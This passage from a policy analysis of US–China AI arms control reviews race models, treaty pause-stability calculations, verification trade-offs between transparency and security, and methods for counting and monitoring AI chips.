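In every row, the safest case is the one where teams don't know where they stand, because they can't tell whether taking a risk would help. Whether private or public knowledge is safer varies. With private knowledge, the weak teams take risks, and a weak team wins only when the other is weak too. With public knowledge, a strong team also takes risks if a strong rival is just behind it.

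In this model the higher score always wins, which is a strong assumption about research. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck by making each state's chance of winning depend on the difference in performance and on a number *m*, called decisiveness. A state whose performance is 0.2 higher has a 55 percent chance of winning when *m* is 1, 77 percent when *m* is 6 and 98 percent when *m* is 20.

Higher decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, because states gain more by cutting corners. If both states' capabilities are public, they may learn that they are far apart and feel less pressure to cut corners, or that they are close and drop their precautions. The second effect is stronger when decisiveness is high, so secrecy is then safer. Openness is safer when decisiveness is low, because even close rivals gain little by cutting corners. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, the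 safer option switches when decisiveness (*m*) is about 6.

It is hard to say whether AI is above or below that line. They expect high decisiveness when a technology improves on an existing one and researchers can predict what their effort will produce. AI fits this description if better systems come mainly from using more computing power in familiar ways. If the next advance needs a new idea, luck will matter more. The answer affects the design of a treaty because inspectors who count a rival's chips also reveal how close the race is, in addition to any military and commercial secrets they might learn.

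The historical evidence from Emery-Xu and colleagues is suggestive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries still published important results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk, and the United States was spending heavily and working in secret. They attribute the change to rising decisiveness, but the United States had also entered the war, which would explain much of it. They also cite the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957, after which President Eisenhower hurried the American programme and had a satellite in orbit within four months. This is good evidence that a government speeds up when it learns of a close rival, but weaker evidence for the model's prediction that the government becomes careless.

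### Does a clear lead buy time?

The main argument for a clear lead is that a country well ahead can wait a little before it responds to a rival's cheating. Gan works this out in detail in his paper. He considers a 36-month pause in which both countries stop improving their models but continue safety research. The danger is that either country breaks out of the pause.

**Catch-up time.** Gan's follower progresses through its own research, at speed *a*, and through copying, which closes a share δ of the remaining gap every month. If the leader stops when the gap is *G*, the follower draws level after

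*T* = (1/δ) ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*) months

If the leader stopped, a follower that had been keeping pace from six months behind without copying would catch up in six months. If copying had supplied about 80 percent of the follower's progress, catching up would take twelve months, because a leader that has stopped produces nothing new to copy. The follower would move quickly at first, then have to do the last part of the work by itself.

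The **response window** is the time a country has to answer a breakout before the breakout succeeds. For the leader, it is the follower's catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. The window shrinks during the pause, even if nobody cheats and the gap in performance stays the same. Gan assumes that both countries keep installing chips, with computing power doubling every six months, so a secret programme that begins in the second year has much more computing power than one that begins on the first day. Catch-up time falls from 12 months to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two years. Inspections guaranteed to find any cheating within ten months would therefore be in time at the start of the pause but too late a year later.

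**The cost of monitoring.** A government compares four outcomes, to which Gan gives these values:

- a successful breakout: 3.2
- a pause that both countries keep: 2.5
- an open race: 1.0
- waiting while the rival advances: 0.6

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If one country cheats and the other finds out in time, the race resumes and the cheating country gets a payoff of 1.0, rather than the 3.2 it gets if it isn't discovered in time. Complying has a payoff of about 2.5, so the two options are equally attractive when the chance of discovery is 32 percent (0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5).

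Monitoring has to provide that 32 percent chance of finding a secret programme within the response window. If the window is twelve months, inspectors who would take 31 months on average to find one are good enough. If the window is six months, they have to find it twice as fast, which costs more. Neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from the pause, which is 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5. At the price Gan assumes, that covers enough monitoring only if the window is at least 6.89 months.

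| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 | Just |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 | No |

After 18.9 months, the window falls below 6.89 months and at least one country would rather race than pay. Even before then, the countries could still end up racing each other. Gan shows that a deal can hold but does not show that governments will reach one.

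A 32 percent chance of discovery removes the expected gain from cheating, but about two in three breakouts would still succeed. A cautious government might insist on at least an even chance of catching a breakout. On the first day of the pause, that would require slightly more monitoring than either country would accept, so with Gan's figures there would be no deal.

#### How much depends on the inputs

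Gan chose nearly all of these numbers. He says the values he assigns to survival and to control of the future are not based on evidence, and he describes 18.9 months as a boundary for the stated inputs, not the expected life of a treaty. That boundary shifts easily when inputs are changed one at a time.

| Change | Last month in which the deal holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
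| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader expects 55 percent of control after a race, not 50 | 10.8 |
| The leader expects 60 percent | 2.9 |

The game also assumes lower risks than the scenario it is based on, in which a race ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. At 80 percent, a leader that discovered a breakout would rather keep waiting than restart the race, so its threat to restart would not be credible until safety research had made the race less dangerous. A deal could therefore begin only in month 6.1 and would last until month 10.4.

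Gan also assumes, less visibly, that a breakout succeeds as soon as the follower passes the leader's frozen position. In his simulation, a follower who cheats from the first day does pass the leader. But the follower then has nobody to copy, and the leader still reaches the final stage first, in month 39.6, after the pause has ended on schedule. Cheating is decisive only if a temporary lead is enough, for example because the follower can use its better models to attack before the leader recovers.

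#### When the two countries are more alike

Gan concludes that similar rivals have less time and need more monitoring. If the follower stays six months behind but does more of its own research, so that copying supplies 41 percent of its progress instead of 81 percent, its catch-up time at the start falls from 12 months to 7.6 and the deal holds only until month 2.5. A follower that copies nothing and keeps pace using half the leader's computing power needs six months to catch up, which is too little time for a deal to begin. With as much computing power as the leader, it needs 4.4 months.

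If the two sides are also equal in capability, a side that cheats takes the lead as soon as it starts. Gan then has to say how large a lead would decide the contest.

| Lead that decides the contest | Last month in which a deal between equals holds |
|---|---|
| 6 months | Never holds |
| 9 months | 5.7 |
| 12 months | 12.4 |
| 18 months | 22.8 |

The figures 12.4 and 18.9 rest on different tests, so the difference of about half a year between them doesn't measure the effect of parity. A follower in an unequal pair succeeds by catching up with the leader, while a cheat among equals has to get twelve months ahead. If winning takes an 18-month lead instead, equals can keep their deal for longer than the unequal pair.

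The leader can cheat too, and its advantage then makes a deal harder. In the main example, Gan gives the follower twelve months to respond. When he lets this window shrink as computing power grows, the date for the unequal pair falls to 12.4 months, the same as for equals. Even that may be too long. If a 12-month lead decides the contest, a leader already six months ahead needs only about six more, which is less than the 6.89 months the deal requires. By this arithmetic, the unequal pair could never begin a deal, although equals could keep one for a year.

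A lead therefore gives the leader more time to respond to the follower, and the follower less time to respond to the leader. Gan's main example includes the first effect but assumes the second does not occur. This is a serious omission for talks between Washington and Beijing, because China would want protection against an American breakout at least as much as the United States would want protection against a Chinese one.

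### Why a leader might not bother

A clear lead also gives a government an alternative to a treaty. In Gan's scenario the leader can stop alone for twelve months before the follower overtakes it, and spending that time on safety research cuts the risk of catastrophe from 80 percent to 29. If both countries stop for the same twelve months, the risk is 27 percent. The deal adds only two percentage points of safety until the pause runs past a year. After 24 months of joint restraint the risk is 7 percent. (All these figures assume that whichever country finishes first also removes the danger from the other's programme. Without that assumption the 24-month pause leaves a risk of 79 percent.)

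In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) examine what would make a leader bargain with a laggard. In their model, the laggard gives up one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The Non-Proliferation Treaty rests on a similar trade, in which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to seek them and received help with civilian nuclear energy. They find that when the prize for winning is high, the rivals can avoid a race only if the capability gap is neither too large nor too small.

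A simplified example with invented numbers shows how both limits arise. Winning the race instead of losing it is worth 100 to either country. Research also brings the laggard everyday benefits worth a net 5, so without a deal it will always do some. Under a deal, the laggard receives technology worth 25. The leader loses 15 in advantage by sharing it, but would lose 5 from accidents if the laggard raced.

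| Laggard's chance of winning a race | Laggard: race or deal? | Leader: expected loss from a race, against 15 for sharing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Race worth 10, deal worth 25: accepts | 10: refuses | Race |
| 15% | Race worth 20, deal worth 25: accepts | 20: accepts | Deal |
| 30% | Race worth 35, deal worth 25: refuses | 35: accepts | Race |

A leader who is far ahead has little to fear and keeps its discoveries, while a laggard who is close behind would rather try to win than accept a deal. With these numbers, a deal is possible when the laggard's chance of winning is between 10 and 20 percent. If the prize were only 20, the leader would share only with a rival that had an even chance of winning, so high stakes can make a deal easier.

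Both governments also have to roughly agree on the size of the gap. Suppose the laggard's true chance of winning the race is 15 percent. If the leader believes it is 5 percent and the laggard believes it is 30 percent, each refuses a deal that would suit them both. Better information would help them reach a deal, although it can also do harm in the racing models.

Stafford and Trager argue that sharing technology can sustain a deal between a leader and a laggard where money would fail. A laggard that takes money falls further behind while the leader keeps working. Eventually the laggard's threat to rejoin the race is no longer believable, and the leader has no reason to keep paying. A sensible laggard foresees this and refuses. Shared discoveries keep the laggard close enough for its threat to remain real, so the leader still has a reason to keep its word. Stafford and Trager also find that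 such a deal can survive without perfect monitoring on either side.

The trade depends on separating the technology the leader shares from the technology the laggard gives up. This was hard with nuclear energy, as it was under Atoms for Peace, and it may be harder with AI, because the same methods and chips can serve a hospital or a cyber unit. The laggard must also accept coming second. China might accept this for a particular type of system, but it's hard to imagine it doing so for superintelligence if it believed the winner would gain a decisive advantage.

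### Why the models disagree

The models partly cover different questions. The two racing models are about how careful rivals will be without an agreement. Gan asks whether both countries can stop, and Stafford and Trager ask whether one can stop while the other continues.

| Model | Most favourable gap | Assumption that drives the result |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Large, if both sides know about it | The higher score always wins, so a close rival forces the leader to cut safety |
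| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Large if both sides know about it; when it is small, secrecy can be safer | How far a small lead settles the race |
| Gan | Large in computing power, with a follower that depends on copying | The follower succeeds by drawing level, and the leader's own breakout is slow |
| Stafford and Trager | Middling, when the prize is high | The leader bargains only with a rival that could still win |

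Researchers disagree even about how the gap affects a race without any agreement. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in an earlier model by Stafford and others, a wider gap raises the risk between bitter enemies and lowers it between milder ones.

The sharpest conflict is over the leader's advantage, which helps the deal in Gan's model but can make a deal pointless in Stafford and Trager's. The conflict arises because the two leaders expect different outcomes without an agreement. Gan assumes that each country gets half of the control after an open race, however far ahead one of them is. A country with a real head start would probably expect more. When Gan raises the leader's share to 60 percent, the follower gains so little from cooperating that the deal ends in month 2.9. He treats the lag and the share as separate inputs and notes that they would have opposing effects if he linked them.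 A wider gap would lengthen the time to respond but weaken the follower's reason to comply. A deal might then be most likely at a middling gap in his model too, though he has not tested this.

Parity still helps in what each side expects to win. Gan finds that if both countries have the same amount of time to respond, a deal is easiest to keep when they also expect equal shares of control, because an uneven split makes cheating more tempting for the country with less to gain. Parity in capability, however, hurts if it means that a few months of cheating would be enough to build a decisive lead, and helps or does no harm if building one takes a year and a half.

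Whether the United States and China could begin a deal depends on China's computing power as well as its lag, so a shortage of chips in China can make up for a short American lead. With Gan's payoffs, if China could no longer copy, a deal could begin only if the lag were at least 11.6 months when China had as much computing power as the United States, 7.3 months when it had half as much, and 4.9 months when it had a quarter.

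American export controls may give the United States more time to respond if China breaks an agreement, a use that their critics and supporters rarely discuss. In Gan's scenario, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months to its catch-up time, and halving its rate of copying adds 2.9 months. But the same controls would leave China with less time to respond to an American breakout and less to expect from a race, so they could also make it less willing to sign.

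## Whether restraint can be checked without exposing secrets

The main obstacle to monitoring may be secrecy rather than money. In Gan's model, a government that worries about cheating buys monitoring until it has enough. But a foreign inspector who counts the chips in a data centre also learns where it is, how well it is guarded and perhaps what runs on it, which would help a rival sabotage the building or copy the work. Two governments can want the same agreement and still fail to sign it because neither will allow the other a close enough inspection. If this happens often, neither the capability gap nor a common interest is enough to explain which agreements governments sign.

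### Why a deal that both sides want can fail

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) examines why states so rarely open themselves to unrestricted inspection by their rivals. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, and two rivals could save money by agreeing to the outcome an arms race would give them. The usual explanation for why they don't is fear of secret cheating, but a state can remove that fear by letting its rival inspect whatever it likes.

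In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state can arm and the other watches it, though they show in an online appendix that the main results still hold when both can arm. In each period, the watching state either offers a settlement of their disputes or takes costly action, such as attacking or building up its own forces. The other state decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to try to arm in secret. An attempt is costly and may fail. The watching state may notice it, and inspections make that more likely.

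A deal has to meet two requirements. Under the **transparency requirement**, detection must be likely enough that cheating doesn't pay. Under the **security requirement**, inspections must not reveal so much that the watching state would do better to attack or arm than to keep the deal. If we leave out the discounting of future gains, and the deal involves no inspectors, cheating doesn't pay as long as

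[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in one period, and τ is the chance that the other side notices an attempt that fails. S is what the two states save by having a deal, and all of it can go to the state that might cheat as a reward for complying. G is what that state would gain from the new weapons, and k is what an attempt costs. A state that cheats loses the reward if its attempt succeeds, because it then reveals its new weapons, or if its attempt fails and the other side notices.

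Suppose that S is 10, k is 1 and an attempt succeeds 10 percent of the time. If the weapons are worth 40, the chance of detection must be at least 22 percent. Doubling their worth to 80 raises that minimum to 67 percent, and doubling the attempt's chance of success instead raises it to 63 percent.

Inspections can raise the chance of detection, but they also reveal other information. Suppose that any inspections good enough to raise that chance above 50 percent would also reveal enough to make an attack worthwhile for the watching state. Then only the first of these deals is possible, although all three would save both states money. Coe and Vaynman call this tension the transparency–security trade-off.

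They also conclude that if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the watching state would see its rival start to arm and could respond just as it would have without a treaty, so it would lose nothing by signing. This depends on their assumption that a state cannot arm very much in one period of their model. That assumption is demanding for AI, because a government that had paused its own programme would need time to restart it.

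### Iraq, warships and missiles

Coe and Vaynman use archives and histories to test the theory on three rivalries. They calculate that these rivalries account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries.

The first is Iraq's conflict with the United States after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at presidential palaces and at the security office that had hidden the programmes. The same office guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq had something to hide.

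Between the two world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or aircraft. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them. Limits on aircraft would have needed inspectors, because a factory could switch quickly from civilian to military planes. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have shown how small its military stocks were.

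The third rivalry is the Cold War, where the most useful case is the talks that led to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place. American officials later realised they could not accept such inspections themselves, because Soviet inspectors would enter their most sensitive factories. In the second round they proposed access to a single production site, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted missiles. Soviet leaders meanwhile concluded that their generals were objecting more to hide incompetence than to protect the country.

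The INF case is strong evidence because the rivals and the weapons were the same in both rounds. But the Soviet leadership changed in 1985, and leaders who have decided they want a treaty may also decide to tolerate inspections. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes the related point that both sides must be open to a deal before it is worth working out how to enforce one. Vaynman has since studied domestic causes, and her 2026 book argues that the uncertainty created by a change of leader or by social unrest can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's summary, *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*.

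The 40 percent figure measures how large these rivalries were, not how much of the spending better inspection would have prevented.

### Telling military from civilian use

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain the difference with two scales.

**Distinguishability** is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses are harder to tell apart.

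**Integration** is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and how cheaply it spreads. The more widely they use it, the more an inspector is likely to learn about things other than the technology itself.

Vaynman and Volpe rated 24 weapon technologies on both scales. Some changed over time, so there are 29 episodes.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Few obstacles to a deal: long-range missiles after 1970 (2 episodes) | Deals that rely on spying or restrict inspectors: warships, aircraft (16 episodes) |
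| **Hard to tell apart** | Deals possible with intrusive inspections: nuclear material (6 episodes) | The "dead zone", where deals fail: cyber weapons, drones, satellites after 1970 (5 episodes) |

The only agreement in the dead zone was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. The pattern fits the theory, but two cells contain very few episodes, and the same researchers both rated the technologies and interpreted the negotiations.

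Talks on freezing the number of missiles failed in 1964, but the superpowers agreed on limits in the 1970s. Vaynman's two studies give different reasons for the later agreement. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe think the rockets themselves had changed. In the early 1960s, Soviet military and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the end of the decade, the military rockets stood in hardened silos, and an observer could easily tell them from space rockets.

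Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone, and they advise governments to regulate how states use it rather than try to limit what they possess. But their data exclude technologies that only improve other weapons, such as electricity, and they describe AI as this kind of enabling technology. They therefore reach their conclusion about AI by analogy rather than from the 29 episodes.

### Where AI belongs on the two scales

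A treaty would limit particular things, such as training runs, data centres or chips, and these differ in what an inspector needs to see.

| | Telling military from civilian use | What an inspection could expose |
|---|---|---|
| **Training run** | Very hard, since one run can produce a model that serves both | The code, the data and the model itself |
| **Data centre** | Hard, though a large one is easy to find | Its weak points, and the work of everyone who uses it |
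| **AI chip** | Impossible by looking at the chip, though inspectors can tell AI chips from most others | Little more than how many there are and where |

Training runs clearly belong in the dead zone, and so do data centres if inspectors have to find out what is running inside. Military and civilian uses of chips are also hard to tell apart, and both armies and companies want them. But integration is a problem because of what inspectors learn, and they can count chips without seeing what the chips are computing. In practice, chips are closer to nuclear material, which inspectors can measure without learning much about the rest of a country's forces.

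A limit on development can also avoid the need to tell military from civilian use. Coe and Vaynman mention that the great powers of the 1920s and 1930s could have banned all motor vehicles. Nobody would have had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones, but the powers would have lost the civilian ones too. Similarly, with a cap on all large training runs, inspectors would need to know only how big a run was, but both countries would give up whatever medicine or business could have gained from larger models.

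### What inspectors could check

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a draft treaty with a cap of this kind. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt progress towards superintelligence. Their draft measures training in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations.

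- It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones are free. DeepSeek's R1 model took about 4 × 10²⁴, four times the limit.
- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips there.
- It restricts research that would make AI more capable without larger training runs, and relies on interviews and whistleblowers to check this.

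Scher and colleagues believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now. They admit that inspections could leak sensitive information, that the United States would give up its lead, and that the political will doesn't yet exist.

#### Finding hidden chips

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide checking into three tasks: watching known facilities, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They consider only whether each is technically possible. They think known facilities can be watched, because inspectors can shut one down as a last resort, and new chips can be tracked, because very few companies can make advanced ones. A single firm, ASML, makes the lithography machines that the most advanced factories need.

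Finding hidden chips is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It had identified the buildings for only 15 percent, though it was looking only for large sites. Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

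The MIRI limit is 16 H100s. An H100 running at half its top speed performs roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 1,000 of them could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 23 days. A site with 1,000 chips would be a tenth of the size that satellites reliably find. Governments would need sales records, electricity data or informers to find it, and Koopmanschap and Barten warn that smaller sites leave fewer such traces. If governments track every new chip, however, they have to find the existing hidden stock only once.

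#### Watching known chips

Even when a data centre is declared, its owner may lie about what the chips are doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) review ways to check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) covers methods including power measurements, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all the data that enters or leaves a group of chips.

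| Method | What it shows | Readiness, and who claims it |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | How many chips there are, and whether they leave | Possible at once, given access (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects and false declarations | Needs little preparation, but nobody knows how well it would work (Baker and colleagues) |
| Power measurement | Heavy use of the chips | Cannot by itself tell AI training from, say, climate simulation (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*) |
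| Slow connections between groups of chips | That the groups cannot easily train a model together, though they can still run one | Needs minor changes to existing technology, and no access to code (Scher and Thiergart) |
| A secure processor beside each chip | Whether the chip is doing what its owner declared | One version could be ready for testing and fitting in under two years (Scher and Thiergart) |
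| Re-running part of a declared training run | Whether the declaration is true | Needs a data centre that both sides trust (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Recording all data in and out | Raw evidence of what the chips did | A proposal that does not cover undeclared chips (*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O*) |

Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to evade chip- and sensor-based methods until research makes substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart say that the great majority of the methods they review need years of work. The MIRI draft, which Scher also helped to write, seems to contradict this, but the two are compatible because access can often replace technology. For example, an inspector beside the chips can make up for a sensor that nobody has built. However, a government with secrets is least willing to grant that access. Inspectors can count chips now without exposing much, but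 checking what the chips do requires either intrusive inspections or unfinished technology.

Coe and Vaynman note that a deal becomes harder to sustain as false alarms become more common, because a state may be punished even if it complies. Their model assumes there are none. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, no published study has measured how often power readings would wrongly suggest AI training.

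AI also lacks an equivalent of the devices that helped verify limits on missiles. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a detector that measured neutrons to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. No accepted test can similarly show that an AI system is dangerous. Slow connections come closest, since they prevent large training runs without exposing any code, but they restrict only the size of a run.

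If Vaynman and Volpe are right about why missiles became easier to limit, governments could also make AI easier to limit by changing the chips it runs on. Scher and Thiergart suggest developing chips that can run existing models but cannot train new ones. Inspectors could then tell permitted chips from forbidden ones without knowing what anyone was using them for.

### The objection that counting does not fit AI

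Dodge and Hochberg think that all of this rests on a category error. Arms control counts weapons and sets a ceiling, they argue, but AI is a general industrial capability. The same model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, and an inspector would see no difference. They conclude that computing time, trained models and engineering talent are all unsuited to inspections or ceilings. (They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section that makes this case, and that they edited it. That doesn't make the argument better or worse.)

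They are right that counting chips cannot check rules on use, and that anyone who has a trained model's file can copy it. But they overstate the difficulty of checking computing time. Their own policy of denying China advanced chips and cloud computing also requires the United States to know where the chips are and who is using them. The United States can try to do this alone, but inspections inside China need Beijing's consent.

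Better algorithms are a more serious threat to counting chips. As they improve, a training run of a given size produces a more capable model, so a treaty would have to lower its limit and inspectors would have to look for smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the first task to become unmanageable. The MIRI draft restricts research for this reason, but researchers can work on algorithms without a large data centre. Counting chips may therefore stop working after some years.

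Detection also deters only if somebody acts on it. An occasional paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Washington is usually reluctant to respond seriously to violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. In Coe and Vaynman's model, punishment always follows detection. If a government instead acted on only half of the violations its inspectors found, a 90 percent chance of detection would deter no better than a 45 percent chance does in the model.

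### Would better verification make the capability gap matter less?

Suppose two pairs of rivals have the same capability gap. In the first pair, inspections are cheap and expose little sensitive information, so both sides accept inspectors, who take four months on average to find a secret project. The second pair relies on satellites and spies, which take thirty months on average. The table shows the chance of finding a project before it succeeds, assuming the chance of detection is the same each month.

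| Time a secret project needs to succeed | With inspectors | With satellites and spies |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 95% | 33% |
| 6 months | 78% | 18% |
| 3 months | 53% | 10% |

In Gan's main example, cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of discovery reaches 32 percent. By that standard, the first pair can keep a deal in every row, while the second can do so only when a secret project needs a full year. If a smaller gap shortens that time, only the second pair loses its deal. With good inspections, the gap therefore has much less effect on whether a deal fails through cheating.

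Ways to check restraint without exposing secrets don't change what each side expects to gain from racing. In Stafford and Trager's model, those expected gains can be enough to prevent a deal. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that the balance of power could matter most when a technology is easy to check, because there are then few other obstacles to an agreement. They observe that China seems unwilling to consider arms control until it catches up with the United States. Parity might then make a treaty on missiles possible but might do nothing to help reach one on cyber weapons.

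The Cold War offers a rough test with real rivals. In June 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, which limited missiles that each side could count from space. In 1978 and 1979 they also tried and failed to ban weapons that attack satellites. The Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans struggled to find a way to show that they would not use it as a weapon. The overall balance between the two countries was the same in both sets of talks, so it cannot explain why one succeeded and the other failed. But the balance in space may have differed from the balance in missiles, so the comparison is imperfect.

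Inspections of AI labs could also narrow the American lead. The follower in Gan's account makes most of its progress by copying, so an inspector who learned how the leading American lab trains its models could help China catch up. Inspectors in a Chinese lab would have less to copy. But Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections are riskier for closed societies, because outsiders know less about them to begin with. So Washington would have most reason to resist inspections of code and models, while Beijing would have most reason to resist inspectors who can go wherever they like. Counting chips at declared sites would largely avoid both objections, but it would miss hidden data centres.

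## Shared danger as a reason to cooperate

Inspectors can tell a government whether its rival is keeping an agreement, but both governments must first want one. According to the shared danger explanation, they will once AI threatens both of them badly enough.

Two governments can both dread a disaster and still prefer risking it to holding back, so a common fear isn't enough to give them a shared interest. They have one when both rank some outcome as worse than mutual restraint. An open race is such an outcome in both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, but both sides prefer mutual restraint to advancing alone only in the stag hunt. To explain a lasting agreement, the danger therefore has to be great enough that each state prefers mutual restraint to advancing alone as well as to an open race.

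### Harmony and cooperation

Robert Keohane, a leading theorist of international institutions, distinguished harmony from cooperation in *After Hegemony* (1984). In harmony, each state's self-interested policy already suits the others, so they have nothing to negotiate. States cooperate when their policies conflict and they adjust them to each other.

Work on AI safety involves both harmony and cooperation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligent system. A country that learns how to control one therefore has a reason to share the method. The United States did something similar in the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing control methods is close to harmony, though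 a method that makes a model more obedient may also make it a better weapon. A cap on training runs requires cooperation, because each country may want the other to accept the cap while it continues training without one.

Axelrod and Keohane (1985), in *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*, name three conditions that largely explain when states cooperate: how far their interests overlap, how much they care about future dealings, and how many states are involved. Perceptions and links between negotiations also matter.

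AI only partly meets these conditions. Two countries lead the technology, which makes bargaining simpler, but Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes, across 37 countries, on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the best humans at all cognitive tasks. Few of these programmes could compete with the leaders today, but more could as the technology gets cheaper. The prospect of future dealings also gives countries little reason to cooperate if one successful breakout would end the contest. Governments can partly restore that incentive by dividing a large promise into small ones, such as a pause renewed every month, as long as a month is too short for a breakout.

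Shared danger aligns states' interests in some respects but not all. Jervis argues that states are more likely to cooperate when they gain little by exploiting others, lose little by being exploited, and would be badly harmed by mutual conflict. A risk of catastrophe reduces what a state can gain by racing while others hold back and increases the harm it can expect if they all race, but it does not reduce the fear of being left behind.

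### How much danger is enough?

A simple example with invented numbers shows how danger and power interact. Two countries can each hold back or advance to superintelligence. If both hold back, they divide control of the future between them, and one country's share is *s*. If a country advances alone, it wins everything, unless it causes a catastrophe that leaves nothing for anyone. The probability of catastrophe is *p*, so a lone advance is worth 1 − *p*. When its rival holds back, a country does better to hold back too if

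*p* > 1 − *s*

Two equal countries each have a share of 0.5, so *p* must be above 0.5. A leader with a share of 0.8 needs only *p* above 0.2, because it would be risking a good position to gain a little more. A follower with a share of 0.2 has little to lose, so it needs *p* above 0.8.

If the rival advances and waiting is then worth nothing, because the rival will either take everything or destroy it, any chance of winning is better than none. Racing is then still the best reply for any *p* below 1. Danger can therefore turn the situation into a stag hunt, but it cannot rule out a race.

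Which of the two happens depends on trust. Suppose that in a race between equals, each country has an even chance of coming first, and the race is as dangerous as one country advancing alone. A country should then hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back, *b*, is greater than (1 − *p*)/*p*.

| Chance of catastrophe | Two equal countries | A leader with 0.8 and a follower with 0.2 |
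|---|---|---|
| 10% | Both want to advance | Both want to advance |
| 40% | Both want to advance | The leader would hold back, the follower would not |
| 60% | Stag hunt: each must be 67% sure of the other | The leader would hold back, the follower would not |
| 90% | Stag hunt: each must be 11% sure of the other | Stag hunt |

In the unequal pair, a danger of 40 or 60 percent isn't enough for a deal. The leader would like one, but it knows that the follower would cheat, so it races too. Both countries prefer restraint only when *p* is greater than the larger of their two shares, so a deal is easiest at parity. The leader can lower this threshold by offering the follower a larger share. If it accepted a 60–40 split instead of 80–20, a danger just above 60 percent would be enough.

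These results depend on strong assumptions. Both countries know *p*, *p* is the same whichever one advances, and they choose only once. A country that advances alone also wins all future control. If it won only 70 percent, two equally matched countries would prefer restraint once *p* was above 29 percent. The example also treats catastrophe as no worse than defeat, which few people would accept if catastrophe meant human extinction. If catastrophe were as far below defeat as victory is above it, the threshold for equally matched countries would be 25 percent.

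### The case that racing serves neither side

Several recent works argue that the danger is already high enough to justify cooperation. *Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, starts from a prisoner's dilemma and changes the payoffs in three steps. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters.

| | Both hold back | Advance alone | Be left behind | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
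| The view they oppose | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After adding the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting that victory would be decisive | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
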